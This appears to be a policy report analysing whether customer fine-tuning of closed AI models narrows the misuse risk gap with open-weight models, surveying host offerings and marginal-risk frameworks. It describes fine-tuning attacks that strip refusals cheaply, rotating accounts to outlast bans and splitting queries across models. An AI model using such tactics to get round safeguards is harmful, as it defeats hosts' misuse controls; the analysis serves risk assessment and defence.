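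So E is probably a better guide to computer-based work than to work that needs hands-on skill. The laboratory trial is inconclusive about today's models, because it used models from mid-2025 and their successors are considerably stronger. It could also have missed a moderate benefit, because few people in either group finished. But it gives reason to doubt that doubling E doubles the danger, for both open-weight and closed models.

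### A ban after 200 queries

E is a rate per request, and a project takes many requests. Participants with AI in the laboratory trial averaged 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over 39 sessions. That is a reasonable length for a hypothetical project, though an attacker might need far fewer or far more.

Let N be the number of requests the project needs and B the number the host answers before it closes the account. The attacker then gets about

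E × min(N, B)

useful answers, where min means the smaller of the two. With the weights, there is no B. Suppose N is 900 and the host closes the account after 200 queries, whether or not the customer has fine-tuned the model.

| Invented example, 900 requests planned | Requests answered or refused | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, intact | 200 | 3 |
| Same model after hosted fine-tuning | 200 | 109 |
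| Weaker open model, fully altered | 900 | 441 |
| Same closed model with weights in hand | 900 | 706 |

Hosted fine-tuning now closes only about 15% of the gap, down from 69%, although the tuned model has not changed. The weaker open model is also now ahead. The tuned closed model would give more useful answers than the open one over this project only if the host overlooked it for more than 800 queries.

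The ban does not affect a project of 20 requests, where the share is still 69%. Using five accounts in succession would cover all 900 requests and bring the share back to 69%, so the difficulty of opening a new account matters as much as the speed of the ban. There is little evidence on how quickly hosts detect misuse, and the figure of 200 is a guess.

An attacker could also divide the work, sending the hardest 200 questions to the tuned closed model and the rest to the open one. By the formula, this raises the number of useful answers only from 441 to 452, because E weights all questions equally. In practice the gain could be much larger if the open model could not answer any of those 200 questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another way to combine the two kinds of model, in which attackers use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

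Copying the altered weights widens the gap. If the person who has them gives the file to nine others with similar projects, the total rises from 706 useful answers to about 7,060, while ten people who share the hosted account still have 200 queries between them.

#### Counting time instead of answers

A count of useful answers says nothing about whether an attacker would give up. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a model that addresses this by converting safeguards into time. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, a project of r requests takes r/Q days on a helpful-only model. With safeguards it takes

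r/Q + e(r)

days, where e(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. A team of paid testers would measure most of e(r), and a separate team would measure how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The risk then depends on how many attackers would persist for that long.

In the invented project, 900 requests at 23 a day take 39 days. If the account were banned after every 200 requests, the attacker would have to replace it four times. If each replacement took ten days, the project would take 79 days. Repeating the fine-tuning job on each new account would add only hours each time. An attacker who had the weights would need 39 days plus the time it took to remove the refusals.

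Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if every safeguard on a hosted model suddenly failed. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level. A host that noticed the failure within that time could repair the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and it doesn't suit attacks that need only a few requests. For hosted fine-tuning, the most important parameter is the number of harmful requests an attacker can make before losing access. With a host's permission, researchers could measure this number by using a fine-tuned model as an attacker would until the host closed the account.

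## Which closed models can still be fine-tuned by customers?

Customers can fine-tune fewer closed models than they could a year ago, and most of those left are old or small. All three attack groups tested OpenAI's models, but the company will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027. Anthropic's only tunable model dates from March 2024. Google's cloud customers, however, can tune a model released in September 2026.

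Hosted fine-tuning narrows the safety gap only for the models that customers can fine-tune. An attacker who trains away GPT-4.1's refusals does not weaken the safeguards on OpenAI's newer models. The attacker also gains little unless GPT-4.1 is more useful than a model they could download.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI told developers on 7 May 2026 that it would close its self-serve platform, on which customers start fine-tuning jobs without negotiating with the company. The closure comes in stages:

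| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create jobs |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer create jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, along with all models tuned from them |

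A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day can use the tuned model for eight days before OpenAI retires it. In some cases, OpenAI sells dedicated capacity to developers who want to keep using a retired model.

In May, OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to anyone without an established account, so an attacker without one can no longer repeat the attack studies there. The studies are still good evidence of how easily training removes refusals.

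The choice of models had narrowed before that. In May, a developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* pointed out that OpenAI offered only versions of GPT-4.1 for supervised training and o4-mini for reward-based training. GPT-5.5 was already on sale.

OpenAI gave a commercial reason for the closure. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes its email to developers, which said that newer models follow instructions and formats much better than older ones. Prompting had become cheaper and faster, so fewer customers needed fine-tuning. Developers on the forum guessed at other motives, such as saving money or a chip shortage. The quoted email does not mention safety, and it would be a mistake to read the closure as a response to the attacks.

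The closure removes a route for attackers, whatever OpenAI's reason for it. But a company that drops a product because demand fell could bring it back if demand recovers. That looks unlikely for now, since Sawers reports that OpenAI will add no new models or features during the wind-down.

### What the other hosts offer

The Google entries below are current as of late November 2026. Amazon's list of tunable models dates from July, and the information on Microsoft's offers comes from announcements made between February and May.

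| Host | Closed models customers can tune | Who can start a job | Newer models from the same developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | GPT-5.5, GPT-6 and others |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite | Google Cloud customers | Gemini 4 |
| Amazon, own models | Nova 2 Lite, Nova Pro, Nova Lite and Nova Micro | Bedrock customers | None for text |
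| Amazon, Anthropic's models | Claude 3 Haiku | Bedrock customers | Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and others |
| Microsoft, OpenAI's models | GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Approved customers for GPT-5, existing ones for the GPT-4o models | GPT-5.6 and others |

#### Google

Google has been opening newer models to fine-tuning while OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service. In spring 2026, a customer using tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro asked on Google's developer forum when supervised fine-tuning would be available for Gemini 3.x models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was due to shut down in June, and Google had not yet opened any successor to tuning.

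Google opened the successor models to tuning over the following months, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. It released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, then added reward-based tuning on 15 June and supervised tuning on 22 June, both in public preview. Supervised tuning of that model left preview in October. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September and opened it to tuning 11 weeks later, on 20 November. Reward-based tuning is still in preview.

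None of these is Google's strongest model. Google released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) between 13 October and 18 November, but by 23 November it had not announced tuning for any of them or for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 2025 customers could tune Google's leading model, so the company has become more restrictive in that respect, even though its tunable models are now much stronger.

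#### Amazon and Anthropic

AWS's documentation page *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku. It was already the smallest and cheapest model in its family when Amazon opened it to fine-tuning, according to AWSInsider's *Amazon Bedrock Users Can Now Tailor Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku Model* (2024). Bedrock customers can now prompt Claude models two generations newer, but they cannot fine-tune them.

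Amazon, by contrast, lets customers fine-tune all four of its own Nova text models listed in AWS's *Models at a glance*, including the newest, Nova 2 Lite. So the best model a developer offers for fine-tuning is not always an old one, though Nova is not usually counted among the leading closed models.

#### Microsoft

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its own terms, so its customers can still fine-tune some models that OpenAI is retiring. In February, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that current customers could keep training both models. Microsoft also lets customers keep using tuned models after it retires the base model. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o may therefore remain usable on Microsoft's cloud after they are no longer available on OpenAI's.

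In April, Microsoft (2026) expanded reward-based training of o4-mini to more than 13 of its cloud regions. The strongest model Microsoft lets customers fine-tune is GPT-5. Reward-based training for GPT-5 left preview in May, but customers need approval to use it (Microsoft, 2026). GPT-5 is no longer close to OpenAI's best model. Microsoft began general sales of GPT-5.6 in July, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on its own platform on 11 December.

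### Hosted fine-tuning of open-weight models

Several companies will also fine-tune an open-weight model for a customer. The service looks much the same, but the host has far less control because the customer could download the base model and fine-tune it elsewhere.

One such service is Tinker, from Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines. It opened to everybody in December 2025, when Thinking Machines' *Tinker* also announced that customers could train Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. By April 2026, the company's *Model Lineup* had 22 entries, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI. Seven are base models, which are trained on raw text and not yet taught to behave as assistants, so an attacker who starts from one has few trained refusals to remove.

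Tinker also gives customers more control than the closed-model services do. It lets customers call the individual steps of training from their own code and, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, download the checkpoints they save. Together AI, a cloud company, similarly lets customers write the training loop themselves, and its *Together Post-Training* describes the results as "custom models you own". Google and Amazon also tune open-weight models, and Google's customers can retrain all the weights instead of an adapter, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

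Thinking Machines' own first model shows how little such a host can enforce. The company released Inkling in July 2026, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that anyone could download the full weights or fine-tune the model on Tinker. Even if Tinker strictly screened every training file and closed the account of anyone who submitted a harmful one, a customer who lost access could download Inkling the same day and train it without screening.

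At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB, so loading it requires 25 chips with 80 GB of memory each, and training it requires more. People without the money or skill to arrange that depend on a host, so screening by Tinker or Together could stop some attackers, particularly those who want the largest models. Screening cannot stop someone with better equipment from altering the model and publishing the result.

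For measuring the safety gap, these services belong with open-weight models, because they only make it more convenient to tamper with models that people could already modify.

### The strongest model a stranger can tune

The relevant comparison is now between the strongest closed model that a new customer can fine-tune without special approval and the strongest open-weight model. If the open-weight model is stronger, a fine-tuning API gives an attacker little extra, because they could download the better model and use it unobserved.

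The answer has changed at least twice in a year. Epoch AI's capability index, on which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart, gives these scores:

| Date | Closed model a stranger could tune | Leading open-weight model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 146.7 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 145.8 | Closed ahead by 0.9 |
| Late April 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 146.7 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | Open ahead by 4.9 |
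| Late June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 156.3 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | Closed ahead by 4.7 |

OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.2 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but customers could fine-tune it only with reward-based training. The June scores come from data Epoch published in late May, so a newer open-weight model could have narrowed the last difference. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch gives a range of 154 to 165 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6, so even a 5-point difference is uncertain.

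In the spring of 2026, an attacker who wanted a more capable model had no good reason to choose a fine-tuning API over an open-weight model. Attackers gained a modest reason in June, when Google opened Gemini 3.5 Flash to fine-tuning.

#### A rough estimate for December 2026

Developers of both closed and open-weight models have since released stronger ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash is now the newest Gemini model that customers can fine-tune. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) singles out GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as open-weight models that can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made closed models commercially successful. Without scores for all of these models on one index, we have to compare them by time lags.

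Suppose the best open-weight model today matches the best closed model of g months ago. Take a tunable closed model that is a months old and was s months behind the best closed model when it came out. It matches the best closed model of a + s months ago, so it beats the open-weight model only if

a + s < g

Gemini 3.8 Flash is three months old, so a is 3 months. The closest comparison for estimating s is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 3 points below GPT-5.5 Pro in May. Epoch's average gap of 8 points corresponded to four months, so a 3-point gap is about 1.5 months, and a + s is about 4.5 months.

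Epoch's general estimate of g was four months, which would put Gemini 3.8 Flash half a month behind the best open-weight model. The inputs are far too rough to support a difference that small, so it is best to treat the two models as equal.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, the closed model, may have stronger cyber capabilities than GLM-5.3. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier, which would give Gemini 3.8 Flash a lead of about two months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), so there could also be no lead.

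The weakest input is s, because Gemini 3.8 Flash may be closer to the frontier than its predecessor was, or further from it. The scores in Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* are mixed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, the model scored 90.8%, up from 81.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had come out less than three weeks earlier. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 45.4%, down from 45.7%.

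The same test is much easier to apply to the other hosts. GPT-5 is 16 months old, GPT-4.1 nearly 20 and Claude 3 Haiku 33, so no plausible value of g puts them ahead of the best open-weight models. Epoch's scores support this. In May, Kimi K2.6 was already slightly ahead of GPT-5, the newest of the three. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the successor to Anthropic's tunable model, scored only 128.

#### What an attacker would choose

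For an attacker, a lead of a month or two over open-weight models would have to outweigh Google's ability to monitor and withdraw the tuned model. An attacker with a long project would probably use a downloaded model even if it were slightly worse. One who needs a few difficult answers quickly, or has no suitable hardware, might still prefer the API.

Open-weight models are already good enough for some serious attacks, so an attacker would not need a closed model for those. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

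Google could change the comparison again by opening Gemini 4 to fine-tuning. Argon, which Google describes as a frontier model, is less than two months old. If Google opened it today, and it matched the best closed models at release, any customer could fine-tune a model about two months ahead of the best open-weight one in general ability, and four to five months ahead in cyber capabilities on Epoch's estimate. Google took 11 weeks to open Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the same delay for Argon would end around New Year. But Google may not open Argon, since it has not offered tuning for any of its larger models after Gemini 2.5 Pro.

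## Do these findings lower the marginal risk of releasing weights?

These findings lower the marginal risk a little, and for most releases today hardly at all. If customers can train the refusals out of closed models, attackers already have a compliant assistant, so a new open-weight model adds less risk than it seems to. But that assistant stays on the host's machines, and the most capable one now available to a customer the host doesn't know is only about as capable as open-weight models that anyone can download.

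### What marginal risk means

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do. A model that describes a pathogen accurately may sound alarming, but if Wikipedia has the same description, publishing the model's weights adds little. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a method, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

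1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would proceed.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

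Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six showed on its own that open models had increased the risk, but they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same models, and the host of a closed model would struggle to tell a criminal's search from a security team's. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody had published the fine-tuned model, people with no expertise could use it.

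The judgement on vulnerabilities is now dated, because it rested partly on the lack of evidence that attackers were using open models in this way. By October 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits. Kapoor and colleagues expected such changes and asked for new assessments as models and defences improved.

#### Five properties of open models

Kapoor and colleagues trace the benefits and risks of open models to five properties. More people can get them, and users can customise them more and run them on their own hardware. The developer cannot withdraw access or easily monitor how people use them.

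A fine-tuning API gives a closed model only one of these properties, customisability, and only in part. Kapoor and colleagues write that users can fine-tune away an open model's safety training, and add that "similar issues also arise when closed models can be fine tuned", citing Qi and colleagues. But they describe the methods that closed developers permit as more restrictive, more costly and limited by the developer's implementation.

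"More costly" is the weakest part of that description, because Qi and colleagues paid OpenAI less than $0.20 for their smallest attack. The rest is still accurate, though hosts offer more training methods than they did in early 2024.

The attacks also come up in the fourth step, where the assessor chooses a baseline. The baseline can be the world as it is or a more restricted release of the same model, for example through an API. Kapoor and colleagues again cite Qi and colleagues' results to warn against assuming that the restricted release would be safe. They use the attacks as a reason to examine a host's defences, but do not conclude that open and closed models are equally risky.

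### The argument from fine-tunable closed models

Others did draw roughly that conclusion, by the following reasoning:

1. The marginal risk of an open release is what it adds to a baseline, and the baseline includes closed models.
2. Customers can fine-tune some closed models until they comply with harmful requests, so the baseline is higher than it looks.
3. An open release therefore adds less risk than a comparison with intact closed models suggests.

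Henderson and colleagues took this furthest in their January 2024 policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. They advised policymakers to focus more on overseeing downstream use, sharing information and reducing risks than on whether a model is open or closed, because fine-tuning APIs "can bridge the risk difference" between the two. At the time, policymakers were considering export controls and other restrictions on open models, partly for safety reasons.

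The brief is inconsistent about how much fine-tuning access narrows the difference in risk between closed and open models. In one place, Henderson and colleagues write that it brings the risks of closed models "closer" to those of open ones. Elsewhere they call the risks "similar", and near the end they write that most closed models can be customised just like open ones, "resulting in the same risks".

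Their experiments support the weakest of these versions. The two tested models were roughly equal on trained refusals, but the experiments did not show how long an attacker could keep using the closed model or whether other people could obtain it.

Henderson and colleagues also qualify the claim. They describe open and closed models as on a "relatively even playing field" for now, and allow that closed models may later prove easier to protect, perhaps at the expense of customers' privacy. Three of the five kinds of protection they list are screening customers' training data, filtering the model's answers, and repeating the safety training after a customer's job. These three depend on whoever runs the service, so someone who has downloaded the weights can skip them.

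Peter Henderson, the brief's lead author, also co-wrote the marginal-risk framework with 24 others. The framework appeared a month later and is worded more cautiously, but the two documents differ more in emphasis than in substance.

### The US government's reply

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) answered the argument. The agency agreed that technically skilled users can get around a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through an API. But it pointed out that a host can moderate the data customers send and add safety examples during fine-tuning, and that these measures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

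This reply mattered because of how the NTIA defined marginal risk. It counted a risk only if it met three conditions:

- The risk is greater when the weights are widely available than when they are not.
- It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines.
- It comes from future releases, over and above models whose weights are already public.

If fine-tunable closed models carried the same risks as open ones, the first condition would not be met and the marginal risk would be zero. The NTIA therefore needed a reason to think the risks still differed.

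The NTIA's evidence was thin. In *Public Safety*, the web version of the relevant chapter, the footnotes cite Zhan and colleagues' attack on GPT-4 as evidence of the problem and a single 2023 paper on open-sourcing for the claim that hosts have remedies that fail on open models. The NTIA also said only that such remedies exist, not that they are good enough. Later results support the direction of its argument more than its strength. For example, adding refusals to the training data made Qi and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo much less effective but was still a poor safeguard.

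#### Why the NTIA still opposed restrictions

Although the NTIA found that a difference remained, it recommended that the government not restrict the release of weights at that time. Its main reason was that the evidence of marginal risk was too limited either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. A ban would also have made that evidence harder to collect, because researchers learn a good deal about models by examining open ones.

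The NTIA also said that restrictions could slow safety research, drive investment and talent abroad, and achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. None of these objections depends on closed models being unsafe. The NTIA explicitly rejected that line of argument, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

The NTIA proposed that the government monitor the field and prepare to act, rather than impose restrictions. It would monitor, among other things, the "policymaking runway", the time between a new capability appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones. The NTIA thought this might be months or years. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that it averages about four months, which leaves a government little time to notice a danger, agree on a response and put it into effect.

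### When the argument holds

The three-step argument is valid, but its strength depends on how capable the fine-tuned closed model is and how long an attacker can keep using it.

#### Equal capability

Imagine an attacker who uses whichever model helps most. Let n be the help they would get from a new open-weight model, t the help from the best closed model they can fine-tune, and p the help from the best of everything else, including open-weight models already released. The new release then adds

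M = max(n, p, t) − max(p, t)

where max means the largest of the values.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best existing open model offers an attacker p = 40 and the new open model offers n = 60. If no host offers fine-tuning, the release adds 20. If a tuned closed model offers 55, the release adds 5. If the tuned closed model offers 40 or less, the release still adds 20, because the attacker would gain nothing by using the closed model. If the new open model is no better than existing ones, its release adds nothing, whatever hosts allow.

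Fine-tuning APIs lower the marginal risk of releasing weights only when the best tuned closed model is better than every open-weight model already available. At present, the best tuned closed model and the best open-weight model are roughly level, so t is about equal to p and the APIs lower the marginal risk of a new release very little. The argument would be somewhat stronger if Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 4.

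#### Equal persistence

The formula treats help as a single number, but the host of a tuned model can cut it off. The invented project from the comparison of useful answers, in which the host closes the account after 200 queries, shows how much this matters. There, a weaker open-weight model with its refusals removed competed with a stronger closed model. Leaving all other models aside, its release would add this many useful answers:

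| Length of the project | No fine-tuning API | With a fine-tuning API |
|---|---|---|
| 20 requests | 9.5 | 0 |
| 900 requests | 438 | 332 |

For the short project, the fine-tuning API eliminates the open model's marginal risk because the attacker finishes before the host reacts. For the long project, it eliminates only about a quarter of the marginal risk. The argument that hosted fine-tuning lowers the marginal risk of releasing weights is therefore weaker for long projects, which most of the worst scenarios involve, than for quick, simple misuse.

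The argument is also weak when the harm comes from people copying a modified model, as with the sexual images, because a fine-tuning API doesn't give unskilled users such a model to download.

#### A baseline that stays in place

Even where the tuned closed model is better and lasts long enough, the host can withdraw it later, while the open release is permanent.

In the earlier example, a developer who releases an open model at 60 when a tuned closed model is at 55 counts a marginal risk of 5. If the host then ends fine-tuning, the next best option falls to 40. The marginal risk of the open release rises to 20, and the developer can do nothing about it. OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning shows that this is a practical concern.

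*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to such comparisons on the same ground. It argues that a new model should not be judged only by comparison with models already available. It especially criticizes judging each open release only against earlier open releases, which it calls a slippery slope.

Each open release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If ten releases each add 5, the help available rises from 40 to 90, but an assessment of any one release would show an increase of only 5. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that small marginal risks could add up in this way until a developer inadvertently released something unacceptably dangerous. It also noted that better defences could keep the marginal risk low even as models improve.

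Fine-tuning APIs can make this problem worse. An API raises the baseline only while it is available, but a developer can use that higher baseline to justify an open release, which makes the increase permanent.

### Looser rules for open models or tighter ones for closed?

If a fine-tuned closed model were as risky as an open one, a regulator could treat open models as leniently as closed ones, or treat fine-tunable closed models as strictly as open ones. Equal risk alone is not a reason to prefer either response.

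Henderson and colleagues used it to argue against rules that single out open models. Murphy and colleagues drew a stricter conclusion from similar evidence, comparing the offer of a fine-tunable model to the release of its "evil twin". Both can be right about the experiments, because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which a comparison between two models cannot settle.

Measuring risk by comparison can also give developers an odd incentive. A company planning an open release could lower the release's measured marginal risk by first offering fine-tuning on a strong closed model, even though this would, if anything, make the world slightly more dangerous.

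Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework has no way to weigh risks against benefits and covers only known kinds of misuse. Anyone using it to decide on a release must also judge the total risk, which OpenAI tried to do in 2025.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that they did this because developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker would modify it.

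They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. This attacker is far better equipped than the customers in the API studies, whose jobs cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars.

Training that rewarded compliance brought the model's refusal rate close to 0%, and the model kept its performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers then trained the model for dangerous skills as well as compliance. They taught it to work on specialist biology problems with a web browser, and trained it in cybersecurity on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

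#### Two baselines

Wallace and colleagues compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking:

| Altered gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests, worse on the rest; about level on average in outside tests | No better on any test |
| Existing open-weight models | Level or slightly ahead on most tests, clearly ahead on finding faults in laboratory procedures | No comparison |

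In outside biology tests conducted with help from the nonprofit SecureBio, the altered model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The extra training barely improved its performance in cybersecurity. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

The comparison with o3 was mainly a test of absolute risk. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model would, for example, meaningfully help novices make known biological threats, so a model weaker than o3 should be below that level too. The comparison with open models was a test of marginal risk, since an attacker who could already download an equally capable model would gain little from gpt-oss.

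In the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 as an upper bound on what an attacker could get from the closed model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. They therefore assumed that closed safeguards fail, as the argument from fine-tuning does, but they justified this by what attackers can do with prompts, not with fine-tuning APIs. Measuring marginal risk against this baseline would understate the risk that gpt-oss adds, because the o3 available to customers still had its refusals, filters and monitoring.

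The comparison with open models, by contrast, somewhat overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss. The researchers did not fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools, so those models were probably capable of more than their scores suggest.

#### The decision to release

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked before the release whether attackers could fine-tune the model to High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High capability. On the second question, OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most tests.

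Wallace and colleagues say that their findings were one factor in the decision. Their work is a more serious attempt to measure marginal risk than most of the policy debate, but they acknowledge several weaknesses. Their training data was small and covered the relevant skills unevenly, their tools were simple, and a real attacker might find better ones. They also compared models only by their test scores, although models can differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, because it wanted to release the product it was testing.

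They warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of open releases could bring the whole field to High capability without any single release making a large difference. They expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace.

Fine-tuning APIs play little part in this reasoning. The marginal risk of gpt-oss looked small because other open-weight models already existed, and it would have looked small even if no closed model had ever been available for fine-tuning.

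### Positions in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats customer fine-tuning as a kind of closed access. Its seven-level scale runs from fully closed to fully open models, and fine-tuning through an API is at the fourth level, just below downloadable weights. The report says that safeguards are "much easier to remove" from open-weight models and that their developers cannot make users install a fix.

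The report cites Qi and colleagues to show that attackers can disable the safeguards of open-weight models by retraining them. Henderson and colleagues concluded from the same experiment that the difference between open and closed models had largely disappeared. Qi and colleagues attacked one model of each kind, so both uses are legitimate but incomplete. "Much easier" is an exaggeration for trained refusals on a poorly screened service, but it is fair for a service with good screening, output filters and monitoring.

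*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) tries to account for both findings. It treats the attack on GPT-4 as evidence that the problem is not exclusive to open weights, but describes removing refusals as "far cheaper and irreversible" when the weights are public. The claim about irreversibility is stronger than the claim about cost, which the figures do not support. The paper cites an attack that removed the refusals of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and the attack on GPT-4 would have cost only slightly more.

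The most detailed recent use of marginal risk comes from people with a stake in open release. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Z.AI, the company behind GLM-5.3. The framework uses existing tools and closed models as the baseline. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard testing for models at the same level, and lighter checks for those well below it.

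They also concede that the contrast between open and closed models is not clear-cut in practice, because fine-tuning APIs can override the safeguards of hosted models. But they still recommend stricter capability thresholds for open-weight models, which is a fairly significant concession for a company that publishes its weights. A capability that would be tolerable behind a host's controls may be too dangerous in a model that anyone can alter, copy and run unobserved.

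If checks get lighter the further an open model is behind the closed frontier, a model with the same dangerous ability will face lighter checks as closed models improve, even though it can do as much damage as before. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this with fixed "red lines" that no release may cross and periodic reviews of how risks add up across releases.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages rather than relying on marginal risk alone. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

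The framework does not adequately account for closed models that customers can fine-tune. It lets assessors judge a closed model as its provider intends to run it, with refusal training and monitoring in place, but requires them to judge an open model with its safeguards removed. This is reasonable if outsiders can only prompt the closed model. If they can fine-tune it, assessors should disregard its refusals and give credit only for the data screening, filters, monitoring and account controls that the host actually applies.

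## Can structured access include customer fine-tuning?

Structured access can, in principle, include customer fine-tuning. Shevlane's original proposal left room for a cloud host to let users make "authorized (but not unauthorized) modifications" to a model they never hold. Shevlane reasoned that people value open-source software largely because they can change it, and that controlled fine-tuning would give users of a hosted model part of that benefit. The proposal depends on the host being able to recognise an unauthorised modification when a customer submits one.

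### What the host has to tell apart

Shevlane's example of control over use was OpenAI's handling of GPT-3 around 2021. The company considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses case by case. A host can sort uses this way because it can tell fairly well what a user is doing from a request and its answer.

Modifications are harder to sort because the host can't reliably tell from a training file how the model will behave afterward. A company building a filter for harmful content may have good reason to train on harmful content, while ordinary material can weaken refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes fine-tuning two small open-weight models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both became substantially less safe, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful data.

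*DataShield* (2026) offers an explanation. Harmless training data did not impair the models' perception of harm, but it made them more compliant in general. A tuned model can therefore still register that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. *DataShield* proposes finding the examples that contribute most to this and removing them before training. The method looks for a "compliance direction" in the model's internal activity and measures how far each example shifts the model along it. Roughly, if v is that direction and Δh(x) is the shift associated with example x, the score is

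s(x) = Δh(x) · v

and the host drops the examples with the highest scores. This is a better test than reading the file for offensive content, because it looks at the effect on the model. But customers often pay for fine-tuning precisely to make a model more responsive, so the examples with the highest scores may include some they care about.

An honest customer can thus end up with an unsafe model, so "authorised" has to describe the result as well as the customer's intention. *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defending hosted fine-tuning, points out that this service makes the provider completely responsible for safety and may expose it to legal liability. The paper also assumes that nobody can separate the harmful examples in a customer's file from the harmless ones. If that is right, a provider can't meet Shevlane's condition by sorting examples and has to control the training or the finished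 model instead.

### Did the attacks refute structured access?

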